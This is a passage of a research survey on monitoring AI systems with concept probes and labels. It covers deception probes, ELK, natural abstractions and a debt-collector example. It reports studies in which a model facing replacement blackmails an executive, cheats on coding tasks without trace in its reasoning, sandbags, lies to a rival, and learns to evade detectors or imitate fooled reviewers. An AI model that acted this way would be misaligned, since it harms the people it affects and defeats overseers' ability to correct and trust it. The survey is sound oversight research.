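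Several of the 16 names refer to nearly the same direction in the model. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave almost the same scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. This is the reverse of the earlier case, where a single name such as "plural nouns" covered many features. A reviewer who saw "forgery" rather than "white lie" on an alert would learn little from the difference.

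It is also uncertain whether these probes detect an intention to deceive, as Natarajan and colleagues believe. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and an airline executive asks about a known software fault. The baseline probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, possibly because the model had departed from its role. It also flagged much harmless fiction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) observes that developers present some probes as deception detectors although the training examples effectively teach them to detect lies.

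Newer results are more encouraging for general lie detectors. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on only one kind of falsehood also detected others. For politically motivated falsehoods, the AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The probes also did well on most of the models with hidden goals, but reached only 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed at maths. Natarajan and colleagues also had difficulty detecting this behaviour, known as sandbagging, perhaps because a deliberate wrong answer looks much like an ordinary mistake.

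### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels can produce an AUROC far below 0.5. Such a score could also mean that the model has learned to hide the truth from the probe.

Jayabahu used a simple game. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should give the true bit to an ally who asks and the opposite bit to a rival who asks. Suppose a researcher wants a probe for the true bit and trains it only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The scores below are invented.

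| Who asks | True bit | Answer the task prescribes | Score from probe A | Score from probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Probe A follows the true bit and probe B follows the prescribed answer. In the ally rows the two labels are identical, so both probes fit perfectly and no amount of ally data can show which one the researcher has. In the rival rows, probe A has an AUROC of 1 for the true bit and 0 for the prescribed answer, and these values are reversed for probe B.

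For any probe, these two AUROCs on rival cases add up to 1, because the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. If the probe ranks a pair correctly for one label, it ranks that pair wrongly for the other. An AUROC of 0.1 for the truth is therefore the same finding as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu then used rewards to train a Gemma 2 9B model on the game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally cases scored 0.006 for the true bit on rival cases. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. Jayabahu claims that a score like the 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues reported is not enough to show that a model has hidden the truth, but doesn't claim that this result explains their score.

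The remedy is to include training cases in which the two labels differ. Jayabahu also changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 from one conversation to the next, so that the probe couldn't succeed by predicting the next letter. For the debt collector, the training data would need conversations in which the instructions call for a false claim, including some where the assistant refuses and tells the truth. Without them, a probe meant to detect true statements might instead detect what the company wants said.

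The same problem affects probes that learn to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones. Suppose the two instructions are equally common, and the model never lies under the honest one but lies 80% of the time under the deceptive one. A probe that detected only which instruction the model was given would then be 90% accurate as a lie detector. When Jayabahu tested whether such probes could tell if the model had obeyed the deceptive instruction, the two usable tests gave AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080, where 0.5 is chance.

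Mixed training has a serious drawback, because it needs labelled cases of deception, which a company may not have for a model it has never caught deceiving anyone. In Jayabahu's comparison, the mixed probe was also trained on about twice as many examples as the other probe. The instructions state the bit outright, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it wasn't just reading a copy. But no model in that version reliably lied to rivals.

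Good results on honest cases give little assurance that a probe will work on other cases. In another experiment, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Words for emotions

Some psychological words have done better. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotion words inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions, which gave one vector per word. They then removed from these vectors the directions along which activations varied strongly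 in unemotional text.

The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking a painkiller, changing the dose from safe to dangerous raised the activity of the "terrified" vector, although only a number had changed. The vectors' main axis also correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and their second axis at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are.

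To test whether the vectors affect behavior, Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. One scenario includes information that a company is about to replace the model and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They ran it on an early version of the model because the final one recognized the scenario as a test too often.

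| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

On programming tasks with no honest solution, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one example, the model cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so someone reading only the text would have missed it. Other results matched the ordinary meanings of the words less well. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail. Moderate steering towards "anger" increased it, but strong steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair for blackmail.

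These experiments show that human emotion words correspond to directions that affect behavior. They don't show that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state but didn't find one. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. A probe designed to detect a speaker's underlying emotion did well on its own test data, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content.

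*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the vectors may instead represent situations, such as running out of options, that people describe with emotional words. Steering would probably give similar results either way. An alert that the assistant is running out of options is useful for monitoring whatever we call it, but a reviewer who reads "desperate" may picture a mental state that isn't there. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found usable emotion vectors in nine small models, though they differed in kind from those in the largest models.

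Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, suggests watching for spikes in vectors such as "desperate" as an early warning. One argument is that desperation can precede many kinds of misconduct, so the company wouldn't have to list them all. But Sofroniew and colleagues did not test the vectors as alarms with a fixed threshold. The "desperate" vector also became active when the model detected that it had used much of its token budget in an ordinary coding session. If a debt collector used the model to talk to customers, who are often desperate, the alarm could go off constantly. Excluding the customers' messages from monitoring might not prevent this.

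### What the words have to do

Detectors for "desperate" seem to work better than detectors for "deceptive", partly because researchers expect less of them. Both kinds learned from text or activations that a model produced on instruction. Sofroniew and colleagues count it as correct when the "desperate" vector responds to a desperate character in a story, whereas researchers count it as a false alarm when a deception probe responds to a fictional con man. The emotion vectors would also have trouble detecting whether the assistant itself is desperate, because they aren't specific to any one speaker.

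Deception is also a more complex concept than desperation. A single passage can show that desperation is relevant, but deception involves a statement, the speaker's beliefs and aims, and what the listener will conclude. Two conversations can contain the same statement and differ in only one of the other elements. An activation pattern at one moment might not contain all of this information.

Steering gives another reason to trust "desperate", since the vector changed behavior in the way one would expect from the word. The truth probes have no such support so far. When Jayabahu steered the Gemma model that always lied with the direction that had read the true bit perfectly, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. A stronger push changed many answers in a Qwen model, but it may only have made one particular answer more likely. A probe can evidently read information that has little influence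 on what the model does.

A mental-state word is most useful in monitoring when it names a measurable pattern and predicts behavior that the company can check, and least useful when annotators must decide what the model believes and intends before they can apply it. For deception, the company can give annotators and detectors narrower labels and have a reviewer judge intent.

| Label | How to check it |
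|---|---|
| States something that the account record contradicts | Compare the message with the record |
| Claims to have done something that the log doesn't show | Compare the message with the log |
| Leaves out a fact that the customer asked for | Compare the question, the record and the answer |
| Plans in its written reasoning to mislead someone | Read the reasoning |

Natarajan and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and test a detector on those. With these labels, the assistant that quoted an outdated record would not be flagged, because its message matches the record. The role-play exercise would still need an exception. The remark about forty customers would pass every check unless the customer had asked who the forty were or the assistant had written down its plan. To catch a true but misleading remark like this, the company would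 have to ask customers what they took the message to mean.

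## Whether an AI system has concepts that match ours

A company can check a message against an account record, or ask customers what they understood, only when someone can find out the answer. If it also uses a detector in cases that nobody can check, it relies on the AI system's internal categories, which may not match the words on the detector's alerts. An ontology is the set of categories in which a person or system represents the world. In an ontology mismatch, some categories on one side have no counterpart on the other. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim believe that people and machines have differing concepts, while other researchers expect capable systems to arrive at many of the same concepts as people.

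### When a goal outlives its categories

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early version of the mismatch argument. Suppose programmers tell a system to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the system later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal will refer to something that its new model of the world may not contain. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

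The proposed remedy is to build a map from the new categories to the old ones and apply the old goal to the result. In de Blanc's example, a system models its world as a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and detect whether it is at an end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A program searched for the maps between the two corridors that best preserved what the system would observe and where each move would take it. The best map matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the system should still go to the right-hand end. It split the new middle position about equally between the old second and third positions.

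If the system had valued the old third position at 10 and the second at 0, the new middle position would be worth about 5. Carrying a yes-or-no label over to new categories can likewise turn it into a matter of degree. Duan uses a similar idea to repair outdated probes, mapping a new model's activations to the old model's. But de Blanc considered his own method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and a corridor with five positions is far simpler than a language model.

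Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the system's sensor readings, since the sensors stay the same. But the system could then reach its goal by manipulating the sensors.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses manipulated sensors as its main example. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor works out what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and choose the actions whose results look good. Some actions would let a thief replace the camera's picture with a false one, and the video would still look good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK)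 is how to train a system to report such information.

An obvious approach is to attach a second output, the reporter, to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using people's answers in cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would match these answers perfectly. A direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's model and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

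| What happens | Can people label it? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief gives up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| The thief hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No |
| The thief tampers with the camera undetectably and takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |

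The two reporters give the same answers in the first three rows, so both would score 100% on a test made up of such cases, however many it contained. They differ only in the last row, where the company most needs the right answer.

As in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the problem is that two labels always agree. The solution there was to add cases in which the labels differ, but here people can't label those cases by watching the video. A company could stage some of them, for example by tampering with a camera without telling the reviewers. That would rule out a reporter that imitates those reviewers, but not one that imitates a better-informed person who can still be fooled by cleverer tampering. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of enriching the training data and found a possible failure in each.

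They also looked for ways to make training more likely to produce the translator. Penalizing complexity might help, because the simulator needs a model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only to find each human concept in the predictor. But if the predictor's model is very large, finding the concepts in it could be more complex than modeling human reasoning. Penalizing computing time seemed more promising, though they could still imagine it failing. Their method is to search for any plausible case in which a proposal fails, so these counterexamples don't show how likely failure is in practice.

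Mistakes in the labels make matters worse, because training then favours a reporter that reproduces them.

Good results on checkable cases therefore support only a limited conclusion about a concept vocabulary. A detector called "deceptive" may have learned "would look deceptive to a reviewer", and precision and recall on reviewed messages can't distinguish the two. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar objection to giving models exams written for people. Such an exam is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise the model may pass without having the concept.

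The problem is much smaller for a label such as "mentions the tax office", because the reviewer sees everything that decides whether the label applies. The problem disappears if the company defines its label by people's reactions, as in "a typical customer would feel threatened by this message", because predicting what people would think is then the correct method.

### Different kinds of mismatch

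The problem in the diamond example arises even if the predictor has exactly our concept of a diamond, so a shared concept is not enough to ensure an honest report. Without a shared concept, it is harder even to define an honest report.

Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch. A system might model the world using more basic physics than we do, which they consider unlikely but useful to imagine. It might use higher-level concepts that we lack, for example by predicting social trends without representing what individual people believe. They worry most about messy mismatches, where parts of the system's reasoning don't correspond to anything a person would recognize as a concept. They thought this was possible for the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognize some structures but not many others.

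Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) applies the argument to what people value. Most of what we care about is latent variables, meaning things we infer rather than observe. For example, people want strangers to actually be happy, not just to be reported as happy, and this includes strangers they will never hear about. But "happy" is a variable in a person's model of the world, and an AI system needs to identify what corresponds to it in the world or in its own model.

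Some human concepts may not refer to anything real. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no system can act on that wish. Trees form a repeating pattern, so examining one helps to predict what others will be like, and even a system with a very different view of the world could notice that pattern. Some concepts used in monitoring may be closer to "ghost" than to "tree". For example, if a language model has no stable intentions, "intends to deceive" may not refer to anything.

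Wentworth also describes a system that learns people's preferences by showing them pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low when its news photographs show mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may therefore learn a preference for keeping killings out of the news. Similarly, if a debt collector trained its assistant to avoid alerts, the assistant could learn to make threats that reviewers don't recognize.

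### The case for shared concepts

Wentworth also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the best-known reason for optimism. It holds that certain summaries of the world are useful for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. If it is right, many human words already refer to categories that a capable AI system will have.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite everyday evidence that different observers share concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing it. Researchers also find many recognizable concepts in neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell then looked for conditions that guarantee one observer's concept can be translated into another's.

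They consider a latent variable Λ and two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation:** once we know Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Λ accounts for everything that the parts have in common.
2. **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

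Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. We can find the temperature by measuring any fair-sized portion of the gas. Once we know it, the exact movements of molecules in one portion give us almost no further information about those in a distant portion.

A concept can meet one condition and fail the other, depending on how we choose the parts. Once we know the bias of a loaded die, its rolls are independent, but a single roll isn't enough to estimate the bias. If we instead treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the next 500 as the other, each part gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias approximately meets both conditions.

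Suppose that Alice's concept is a natural latent and that Bob uses some other concept to explain what the two parts, X₁ and X₂, have in common. Bob's concept must contain any information the parts share, or it would not explain the connection. Alice's concept is shared information, because either part reveals it, so Bob's concept must determine Alice's. No weaker condition than being revealed by either part would guarantee this. Bob could choose all of X₁ as his concept, since knowing X₁ trivially explains its connection with X₂. His concept would then determine Alice's only if hers could be computed from X₁ alone. By the same reasoning, hers must also be computable from X₂ alone.

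The result tolerates small errors. In one calculation, a person flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

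The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, agree on what the parts are, and each have a concept that explains the connection. Some pairs of parts may have no natural latent. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Christiano and colleagues already assume that a direct translator is possible, but they worry that training will produce something else. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the observers would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

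### Testing "oak" and "harmful"

The word "oak" is an approximate natural latent for two parts of a tree, its leaves and its acorns. Someone who knows trees can recognize an oak from either part, so the word meets the redundancy condition. Once we know that a tree is an oak, we learn much less about its acorns from its leaves than we did before. We still learn something, because there are many species of oak and because a drought affects the whole tree. The name of a species would be a better natural latent than "oak".

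"Harmful" does much worse if the parts are the two halves of a conversation. "Take two more tablets" can be good or dangerous advice, depending on how many the user has already taken. Redundancy fails because neither half alone may be enough to tell whether the conversation is harmful. Mediation fails too, because knowing that a conversation is harmful leaves much of the connection between its halves unexplained. Suppose half of all harmful conversations are tax scams, which mention tax in both halves, and the rest are violent threats, which never mention it. Both halves then mention tax in 50% of harmful conversations, compared with 25% if the halves were independent. "Tax scam" explains more of the connection, which is another reason to prefer narrower labels.

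We could instead treat two people's verdicts on the same conversation as the parts. Redundancy then requires that we can infer one person's verdict from the other's, which is roughly what annotator agreement measures. "Harmful" failed this test with the DisaBench annotators, though a detailed definition might help.

Even if all annotators agreed, the natural latent might only be "what people call harmful". A system that predicts annotators' verdicts well would have that concept, but so would the human simulator. High agreement among annotators makes it more likely that a system uses a word as we do, but it doesn't show that the system will apply the word correctly where people are fooled.

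Research on natural latents includes little about such words. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by someone studying the theory, criticizes the theory's usual examples for being gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely anything like "friendship" or "goodness". Readers suggested additions, including "threat" and "honesty". One argued that "honesty" has approval built into its meaning, since people hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest even though it deceives the enemy. Another reader thought that luring enemies into a trap with a white flag is dishonest, because both sides benefit from being able to surrender. If approval helps determine where the word applies, a system that doesn't share that approval may apply the word differently, even if it has the same facts.

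### Whether concepts depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that minds converge on the same concepts mainly because the minds are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Goals also matter. The post describes a game in which players can change the colours of 36 black or white squares on a grid. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a black square in the middle with a white rim. The players differ only in their goals, but a short program for the first needs the concept "top half", and a short program for the second needs "middle".

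A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that people can't see infrared or radio waves either, yet they developed concepts for both as their abilities grew. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural concepts, weaker systems use some of them, and a very general system needs nearly all of them. The defender accepted that the hypothesis would be wrong if generally capable systems with different goals didn't converge on the same concepts.

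The grid game doesn't test this, because neither player needs general abilities. But the objection still applies to monitoring. A debt collection company wants the category "threat" to protect customers. An assistant trained to collect money has more use for a category such as "messages that get people to pay", which includes some threats and some friendly reminders. A capable assistant could probably represent both, and the company would have to check which one its detector had found.

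People's goals may affect even the words for ordinary objects. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, since stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. On this view, "chair" is more like Barsalou's categories made up for a purpose than like "oak".

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a third position. Different learners may arrive at the same concept when they face similar data and pressures. The post compares concepts with the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but look alike because both animals have to swim fast. But such convergence can depend on other features. Squid also hunt in the sea, and they look nothing like sharks because they have no spine.

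The post's main evidence comes from image classifiers. Standard classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make them label an apple a toaster when people still see an apple. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, an attack made an elephant green and added spikes to get it classified as a dinosaur. The network could learn the human-like concept, but only with the right design.

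Some readers thought the new hypothesis hardly differed from the old one. One pointed out that wings evolved repeatedly because physical laws allow only certain ways of flying, so the world and the pressures are parts of the same explanation. For monitoring, though, the two hypotheses lead to different expectations about what happens when conditions change. If a concept arises only under narrow conditions, a new design or heavy training could make the system's version differ from ours. Training an assistant to avoid setting off a detector is a search for the detector's weaknesses, much like searching for pixels that make an image classifier label an apple as a toaster.

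### What the formal results cover

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the ELK problem mathematically. It defines an honest answer as one that reports what the system considers most probable. In one of its examples, a system learns from code that an engineer has labeled correct or incorrect. The system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct.

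They prove two main results about systems that perform as well as possible under the training objective. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs this well will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator, provided that the training process does not favor some equally capable systems over others.

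The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that honesty is unlikely. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system and favour one kind of reporter over another. The first result is more worrying for a company with ordinary annotators. If they regularly mistake stern reminders for threats, the detector that scores best on their labels will make the same mistake.

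Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of those variables. They acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside. Their results therefore show that reporting can go wrong even when people and the system share the same concepts, but not what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something missing from the system's model.

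*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses differing categories in a theory of how to learn people's values from their feedback. In an earlier experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can conclude that the evaluator values grasping, and reward actual grasping instead.

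Their model assumes that people judge behavior by adding up its features:

rating = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (value of the feature)

Suppose a reviewer cares about two features of a message: whether it announces an unwelcome consequence, which adds a to its rating, and whether that consequence is violent, which adds b. The company shows the reviewer only violent threats, which have both features, and the reviewer rates each at −10. The company can then work out that a + b = −10, but not what a and b are. The tax-office message has only the first feature, so its rating should be a, which could be −2, −8 or some other number. The company can find both values by showing the reviewer one message that announces an unwelcome but non-violent consequence. If the reviewer rates it at −2, then a is −2 and b is −8.

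Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the combinations the person believes are present in the test cases. A company should therefore vary the features of its test messages independently.

Nobody has a full list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that a different set, such as an AI system's own features, can stand in for it under two conditions. First, there must be a linear translation that calculates each human feature as a weighted sum of the system's features and fits what the person believes about the test cases. Second, the substitute set must leave no ambiguity of its own.

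For example, a system might have separate features for financial and physical consequences. "Unwelcome consequence" could be the sum of the two, and "violent" could be the physical feature alone. But the debt collector's revised definition of a threat requires a message both to announce a consequence and to make it depend on payment. If the system has one feature for each requirement, both features must have a weight of 0, because neither alone should count as a threat. The weighted sum is then 0 even when both features are present. The system would need another feature for the combination, or the company would need a rule such as GAVEL's AND.

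Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute set from existing AI models, and note that sparse autoencoders also use linear maps to find features that people can interpret. They offer no experiment to support this proposal. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since the features of the autoencoders they studied rarely matched even a token's first letter.

### Similar geometry and different boundaries

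Researchers can measure how similarly two systems represent things, even if the systems use different numbers internally. In one method, they calculate the distance between each pair of items on a list, within each system. The similarity score is the correlation between the two sets of distances. Researchers can also use this method to compare a model with people, using people's ratings of how similar the items are.

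For neural networks, the best-known claim is the Platonic representation hypothesis, from work at MIT, which suggests that models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a 2026 study in which researchers at the university revisited this claim, examined what the similarity scores meant, and found a more complex picture. Some common measures give unrelated systems a score above zero, especially with many dimensions and few items, so raw scores need to be compared with scores from shuffled data.

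Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they agree with the world. Most models learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people wrote. They could become alike because they share this material, and a system that learned mainly from its own experience might not resemble them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors are arranged in a way that follows human ratings of pleasantness and intensity fairly closely, which is some direct evidence that its emotion concepts resemble people's. But this arrangement doesn't show at what point the model would start to call a message "desperate".

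Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't show whether a model draws a category's boundary where a person does. Suppose a person and a model place ten messages identically on a scale of menace, one at each number from 1 to 10. All the distances between messages match, so the similarity is 1. But the person counts messages as threats from 7 upwards, and the model counts them from 4. They disagree about three of the ten messages, and their kappa is only 0.44. If most of the company's messages fell between 4 and 6, they would disagree about most of them. Barsalou's students differed from one another in the same way. To find out whether a model shares a boundary, the company has to test it on labelled cases near that boundary.

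### What each position predicts

| Position | Physical words ("knife") | Social words ("promise", "threat") | Moral words ("harmful") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch argument | A translation probably exists, but training may find what people would believe instead | The same risk, and more depends on facts that people can't see | There may be nothing in the system's model for the word to refer to |
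| Natural abstraction hypothesis | Most capable systems will share them | Systems that have to predict people will share many of them | Undecided, and some supporters are doubtful |
| Concepts depend on the observer | Shared by systems with similar senses and uses for the object | Shared only if the systems also have similar aims | Shared only if the systems have similar values |
| Convergent abstraction hypothesis | Widely shared, though the details depend on design | Shared by systems that learn from human data | May agree in ordinary cases and separate under strong training |

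The positions differ least on words for physical things. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that even aliens would have arithmetic and approximate objects, and that aliens who lived at our scale would have something like containers and tools. It predicts that only those who studied the Earth or learned from human data would have "money", "smile" and "promise". Current language models have learned from human data, so a company can reasonably start by assuming that its assistant has some version of "promise" and "threat".

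The disagreement matters most for the concept "good". The same post mentions that Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, led some people to believe that training can find a general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, it should survive further training, but if it is only convergent, it may match ours on every case anyone has tried and then fail when a system optimizes hard for it. One commenter, though sympathetic to natural abstractions, guessed that "good" is not one of them. Another thought that human moral ideas evolved in a species that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated members, so people everywhere might share them while intelligent insects might not.

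Nobody has yet tested these predictions against each other by training generally capable systems on similar information but with different goals, then comparing where they draw the boundaries of "knife", "promise" and "harmful". A company can run a small version by testing its detectors before and after it trains the assistant to avoid alarms. The test needs messages whose true labels the company knows from records that the reviewers don't see. If, after the training, the detector for "names a public authority" still matches the records but the one for "harmful" matches only the reviewers' opinions, the company will know that it can still use the first label, but not the second, in cases nobody can check.

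## Using new words or free text where existing words fall short

If "harmful" fails that test, a sharper definition may not help, because the detector may have found a category that people have no word for. The debt collector could introduce a new word for the category, or give up the fixed list and have a model describe the assistant's activations in ordinary sentences, and researchers have tried both approaches.

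### The case for new words

A neologism is a new word for a concept that existing words do not capture, as "doomscrolling" was a few years ago. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need such words to understand AI systems, partly because familiar words invite confirmation bias. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative. Readers will assume from the name that the unit tracks sentiment as people understand it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one. A similar mark on "desperate" might stop a reviewer from picturing a mental state. The paper reports no test of whether such labels change what readers conclude.

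They also argue that a successful word is neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost no information. The debt collector might coin "paypush" for lawfully pressing someone to pay by mentioning an unwelcome consequence. The word would cover the tax-office message and a warning of court action, but not a friendly reminder. Annotators would still need a definition and an agreement test, as they would for any category made up for a purpose.

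### Training a word while the model stays fixed

A language model can learn a new word too. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it when the model starts processing a text. The method has three steps:

1. Add the new word to the model's vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, such as a copy of an existing word's.
2. Put the word into ordinary requests. Pair each request with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
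3. Adjust the embedding until the model favours the responses that show the concept. All the model's other numbers stay fixed.

A request without the new word therefore gets exactly the treatment it got before, which is an advantage for a system already in use.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this on the small model Gemma 2B. In the length experiment, requests asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, with the new word in place of "ensure". The original model never reached the requested length on the test requests, but the model with the new word reached it much more often. The new word captured only length, and one tiramisu recipe of the right length lists ladyfingers among the ingredients but never uses them.

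The diversity experiment used a guessing game with one correct number between 1 and 9. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find the number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. A new word trained on varied responses made Gemma's guesses more varied and considerably raised its chances of finding the number.

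A third experiment used a new word to communicate from machine to human. Gemma rated seven of its own responses to each of 50 requests, and researchers trained the word on the difference between the best and the worst. When asked for responses that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma produced ones it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good". The gap is small, partly because Gemma gave most responses a 4. But one "extremely not good" response refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds, which fits Gemma's tendency to rate refusals low. The debt collector could train a word for what its assistant rates as a good message to a late payer, then ask for an extreme example. If the result was a threat, the company would have learned something about the assistant's ratings that no existing label had shown.

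### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts on a newer Gemma model and then asked it what they meant. To check an answer, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured the effect as

share of gap closed = (score − original model's score) / (training examples' score − original model's score)

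Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked a model for synonyms of a new word trained on single-sentence answers. One suggestion, "lack", looked like a mistake, but asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. This closed 65% of the gap to the training examples, which averaged 1.2 sentences. "Lack" also shortened the responses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

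| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions are summaries that Gemini wrote from the model's answers to twelve questions. The one for wrong answers had the largest effect in the table, but it is an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. A person who read it would expect gibberish, although the word was trained on incorrect answers. The check shows that a description changes what the model does, but not that a reader can learn from it what the word means. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both studies, adds that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what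 they have learned.

Machine-only synonyms matter even to a company that never coins a word. If "lack" can mean "brief" to a model, a word in the instructions for a language-model judge may also have effects its author didn't intend. The company should test the wording on labelled cases, even if it seems clear.

### Teaching machine concepts to chess grandmasters

It is harder to test whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that scored higher along the moves it chose than along worse alternatives, then filtered these candidate concepts twice.

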